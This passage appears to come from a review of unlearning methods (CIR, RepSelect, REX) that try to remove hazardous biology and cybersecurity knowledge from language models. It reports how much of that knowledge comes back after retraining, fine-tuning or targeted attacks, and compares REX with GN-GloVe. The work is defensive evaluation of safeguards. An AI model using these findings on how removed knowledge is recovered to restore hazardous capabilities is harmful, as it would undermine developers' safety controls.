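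These ratios are large mainly because the other methods barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means that the best of them in biology lowered it by at most 1.25 points. The tests were also small, with about 22 questions in biology and 33 in cybersecurity. When Sondej and Yang left out the training that protects other knowledge, accuracy after retraining was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above chance.

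The choice of loss also mattered. A loss that only lowered the score of the right answer's tokens stopped the model from recalling the answer, but the model could still recognise it among four options. Losses aimed at intermediate layers affected both recall and recognition.

### Damping instead of deleting

The successor to CIR, from Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, weakens the shared directions without deleting them completely. It adds up the gradients for the whole forget set and finds the 512 directions in which they are strongest. Each direction has a strength λ, and the smallest of the 512 strengths is λ_min. RepSelect damps the inputs and the gradients by a factor of λ_min / λ each, so it multiplies the update's component along a direction by

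(λ_min / λ)²

If three directions had strengths of 10, 5 and 1, the update would keep 1%, 4% and 100% of its components along them.

Sondej and colleagues also measured which directions different kinds of training change. For one layer of Llama 3.1, they ranked the directions in which hidden states for hazardous biology vary most. The top 50 also accounted for 36% of the variation in ordinary biology text, so they are hardly specific to hazards. Those 50 contained 34% of the change that retraining on hazardous text made within the analysed directions, compared with 33% to 41% for four standard unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. This supports the explanation that ordinary unlearning and retraining act on the same shared directions, so one easily cancels the other.

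RepSelect was tested on three models and five targets: hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people, answers that encourage animal abuse, and flattery. Each test measured the average probability that a model gives to each token of the unwanted answer. After the models were retrained on separate examples, RepSelect's reduction in this probability was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five older methods, with a median of 10. The table gives some of the probabilities.

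| Model and target | After RepSelect | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 |

The biology results held up well after retraining. Much of the effect on animal abuse disappeared, leaving each token about 13% less likely. Over a 50-token answer, this compounds to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.001, making the whole answer about a thousand times less likely. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and aimed the retraining at the directions it uses recovered less than with ordinary retraining.

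The comparison with older methods depends on a strict limit, which stopped each method once its predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted slightly from the original model's. Within that limit, NPO and RMU barely reduced the biology probabilities. RMU normally damages the model more and lowers scores much further, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that retraining would reverse most of that reduction.

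Both methods have a more serious limitation for hazardous knowledge. Their forget sets consist of short sentences that restate the facts in the test questions, 189 in biology and 298 in cybersecurity for RepSelect. The results show that a model can durably lose facts someone has written down, but developers want to remove a whole subject. Sondej and Yang say that covering biology and cybersecurity properly would take orders of magnitude more facts. Computing time would be manageable, since CIR needs less than three seconds per fact on one chip, but they say that publishing such a list would itself be dangerous.

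### Moving knowledge into parts that can be cut out

REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, changes the model's structure. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, for instance, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses 8 for each token, plus one that is always on.

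REX has four steps:

1. Add eight new experts to every layer, copied from those that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Cut the new experts out.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to what is left.

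On Qwen3.5, these steps lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4% and MMLU accuracy from 82.4% to 77.2%. Cutting out the experts lowered biology accuracy only to 62.9%, and RMU caused the rest of the drop.

The new experts contain a great deal of the knowledge. Putting them back into the finished model raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the RMU step, the model scored 62.9% without them, so the rest of the model must also have held much of the knowledge. The training in step 2 had therefore copied knowledge into the new experts at least as much as it had moved it there.

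A control on another model, Intern-S2, shows that it matters which experts are removed. The expanded model scored 79.4% in biology with all its experts. Removing the new experts lowered this to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at 78.9%.

The researchers then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. They did this in two ways for REX, once with the new experts already cut out, and once with the experts put back for the training and then cut out again. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy before and after this training.

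| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, trained after cutting | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
| REX, cut again after training | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

The last row, the paper's main result, is the best in the table. On Qwen3.5, only 20% of the lost accuracy returned, compared with 87% for RMU. But this protection only works if the developer does the training with the extra experts in place. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the row above is a better guide to what happens after release. In that row, 60% of the lost accuracy returned on Qwen3.5, 65% on Intern-S2 and 49% on Gemma 4.

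For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, training after cutting returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before the RMU step, at 62.9% and 64.3%. The simplest reading is that training undid the RMU step and left the effect of the cut intact. If so, REX removes some knowledge and suppresses the rest. Gemma 4 fits this reading less well, since its accuracy was 70.2% before the RMU step and only 55.7% after training.

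Cybersecurity results were better. When the experts were cut out and the models were then trained further, accuracy was about 36% on all three models. When the experts were cut out again after that training, accuracy was 27% to 34%.

REX also makes a model worse at ordinary biology. Intern-S2's accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the target was 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after the same RMU step without cutting. On other subjects, the two versions differed by only one point.

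### REX and GN-GloVe

GN-GloVe used the same strategy on word embeddings in 2018, reserving one coordinate of each vector for gender so that users could keep or drop it. REX likewise gives developers a complete model for vetted researchers and a reduced one for the public.

Reserving part of a vector or model for a property doesn't remove that property from the rest. A classifier still correctly predicted the original bias of 96.53% of unseen words from their GN-GloVe vectors. In REX, the old experts keep some of their earlier knowledge, and step 2 doesn't change the attention layers or the experts that are always on. GN-GloVe had an advantage over REX because it separated gender while the vectors were first being learned, whereas REX starts with a model whose hazardous knowledge is already spread through its weights.

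The evidence for REX is also stronger than that for GN-GloVe because the REX team trained their models further and measured what knowledge came back. The GN-GloVe team mostly checked the embeddings' components along the gender direction and performance on coreference. However, the REX team ran only some of the tests that have exposed leftover knowledge after other methods.

| Test | Result for REX |
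|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Near chance in cybersecurity, 5 to 9 points above it in biology |
| Cutting random experts as a control | Passed on Intern-S2 |
| Further training on other subjects | Partly passed, better than RMU |
| Retraining on some hazardous facts and testing on others | Not reported |
| Probes on hidden states | Not reported |
| Deleting a direction from hidden states | Not reported |

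Deleting a direction would be especially informative because REX ends with RMU, and deleting a single direction has restored much of what RMU suppressed in other models. If the same edit raised Qwen3.5's biology accuracy from 32.4% towards 62.9%, it would confirm that only the cut had removed any knowledge. Probes and retraining on hazardous facts could then show how much of the 62.9% reflects knowledge that the cut did not remove.
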